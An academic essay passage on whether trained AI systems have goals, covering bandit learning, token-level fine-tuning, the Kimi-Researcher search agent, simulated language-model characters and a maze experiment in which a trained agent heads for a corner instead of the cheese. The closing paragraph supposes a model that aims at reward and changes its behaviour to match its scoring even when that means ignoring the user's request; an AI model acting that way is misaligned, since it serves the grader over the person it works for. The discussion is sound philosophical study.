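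Butlin's reason for denying goals to the simple imitator doesn't apply here, because supervised training has produced a second learning process, inside the network, that uses information about the consequences of actions. The relevant test is whether any learning process uses this information, even if the original training was supervised.

### One choice at a time

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at different rates. If one option gives a point 30% of the time and another 60%, the system can learn from the rewards alone to prefer the better option, and in an idealised case this learning follows the same equation as natural selection. But the system's choices don't change the situation it faces next. Butlin therefore says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents.

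This verdict may also deny goals to some animals. Butlin illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. If each peck is treated separately, the bird's task is a bandit problem. The rat has a stronger claim to goals, because pressing the lever only puts food within reach, and the rat must then go and eat it. Butlin could reply that birds learn through a mechanism that also handles longer sequences of actions. But so does the formula that DQN uses, even in a system that has only ever faced two levers, so this reply would imply that some bandit systems have goals too.

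Whether training gives a system goals also depends on what counts as one output. If each answer counts as a single choice, fine-tuning a chatbot on ratings of single answers is a bandit problem. But the model writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Training can favour an opening such as "Step 1" because it leads to a better answer. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on Butlin's later work, he accepts that this kind of fine-tuning makes a chatbot sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, though training covers single prompts and not whole conversations.

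Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. Chatbot training is a good example, since the same training run can be treated as a one-step problem or a long sequence of steps, depending on where one divides the outputs.

### Two hundred web pages

In 2022 Butlin argued that language models with only pre-training are not agents. When such a model writes, its outputs become its inputs, but in pre-training the next token always came from the training text. He still considered prediction a step towards agency. A model that could predict people's replies could choose its words for their effects, if it also had a way to evaluate those effects.

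Reinforcement learning over long episodes can supply the evaluation. In June 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described Kimi-Researcher, a language model that it had trained in this way to answer difficult questions with a search engine, a text browser and a tool for running code. The model took 23 reasoning steps per task on average and explored more than 200 web addresses. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right, so a good search earned nothing in itself. In a successful run of T steps, the company experimented with giving step i the reward

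r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the answer and γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.95, an opening search gets 60% of the reward when ten more steps follow it, but only 36% when twenty do. Training therefore favours searches that lead quickly to a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the model's score rose from 8.6% to 26.9%.

Kimi-Researcher meets Butlin's 2022 conditions about as clearly as DQN does. A search changes what the model reads next, and training strengthened the tendency to make searches because of the outcomes they led to. Much of what the model does, such as spelling its queries correctly, comes from pre-training. This is compatible with Butlin's account, which doesn't require every output of an agent to be an action.

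His later criterion, as the slides report it, is that an agent can produce outputs because of its sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it modifies itself, in response to information about goals, so that its outputs become more likely to achieve those goals over several steps. It need not change its weights. In Joon Sung Park and colleagues' 2023 simulated town, each of the 25 characters runs on a language model with stored memories and a written list of goals. These characters count as agents because their memories and reflections let them learn what works. A chatbot with no fine-tuning is now a borderline case, and its status depends on how systematically it learns from the text it is given.

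In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that systems like these characters have desires as well as goals. Butlin disagrees, using an example from Warren Quinn (1993) of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but sees no value in doing so. The urge combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it gives him no reason to act. Butlin concludes that a desire must also figure in practical reasoning, and that the processes by which a system acquires and revises its desires must tend to make them coherent. The characters fail the coherence condition because designers wrote their goals and reflection changes only their memories.

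In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea makes coherence a requirement of agency itself. A system that advances one goal at the expense of another, and then does the reverse, undermines itself however well it plans each step. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and says that people often lack it too. Perrier and Bennett argue in *Position* (2025) that we can't assume language-model agents sustain coherent goals. Training over long episodes should help somewhat, because a run that undoes its own work is less likely to be rewarded, but it doesn't reward consistency from one episode to the next.

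### Cheese in the corner

Saying that a network was trained to lower a loss describes what the training procedure did, and doesn't imply that the network aims to lower its loss. Natural selection favoured owls' appetites because they helped owls reproduce, but a hungry owl is trying to catch a mouse, not to produce descendants. AlexNet is an even clearer counterexample, because training lowered its loss without giving it any goal in Butlin's sense.

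The inference also fails in reinforcement learning. Butlin points out in a talk that, in simple forms of this training, the reward arrives and changes the weights only after the network has processed an input. Training can therefore raise the reward without building anything in the network that represents reward.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments in which they rewarded a network for guiding a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. This behaviour gives no reason to think that the network wanted reward and wrongly believed the corner would provide it, though it doesn't rule this out.

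Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a similar network in 2023. They found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the location of the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by altering them. The network seems to have had one tendency to move towards the cheese and another to move towards the corner, and where the mouse ended up depended on the maze.

A selected-effect theorist looks for the outcome that explains why training kept the behaviour. Going to the corner earned reward only because the cheese was there, which favours the cheese as the goal. But if the network steered by the corner, the corner also helps to explain its success, just as size and movement help to explain the frog's. Butlin's own account points to greater reward over the episode as the goal, though he warns that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. By his standard,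 a mouse that reaches an empty corner has failed, whatever the network represents.

A goal in the richer sense requires an inner state with the function of bringing about what it represents, like a desire on Papineau's theory. The cheese channels don't clearly qualify, because they may only represent where the cheese is, while fixed wiring later in the network turns the mouse towards it.

A model that follows written instructions comes closer to having goals. If training on many different tasks keeps components because they make the model do what each instruction asks, their function is relational, like that of the mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to whatever it is sitting on. An instruction that nobody has given before can then set a new goal, just as a new surface sets a new pattern for the skin. On this approach, Kimi-Researcher's goal in a given episode is to answer the question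 it was given. Training alone may not settle whether that means finding the truth or producing an answer that the scoring procedure will accept.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because the models don't generate their own norms or goals. Goals that come from instructions don't meet this requirement. For example, a sheepdog that fetches ewes when its handler whistles is plainly pursuing a goal, but the goal came from the handler. The dog also has goals that no handler gave it, and such goals are harder to find in a language model.

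Training could still produce a system that aims at reward. Suppose the scoring rule varies from task to task and the model's input contains clues about it. Components that track the rule would then help the model score well, and training might keep them for that reason. Researchers could look for such an aim by giving the trained model false information about the scoring and checking whether it changes its behaviour to match, even when this means ignoring the user's request.
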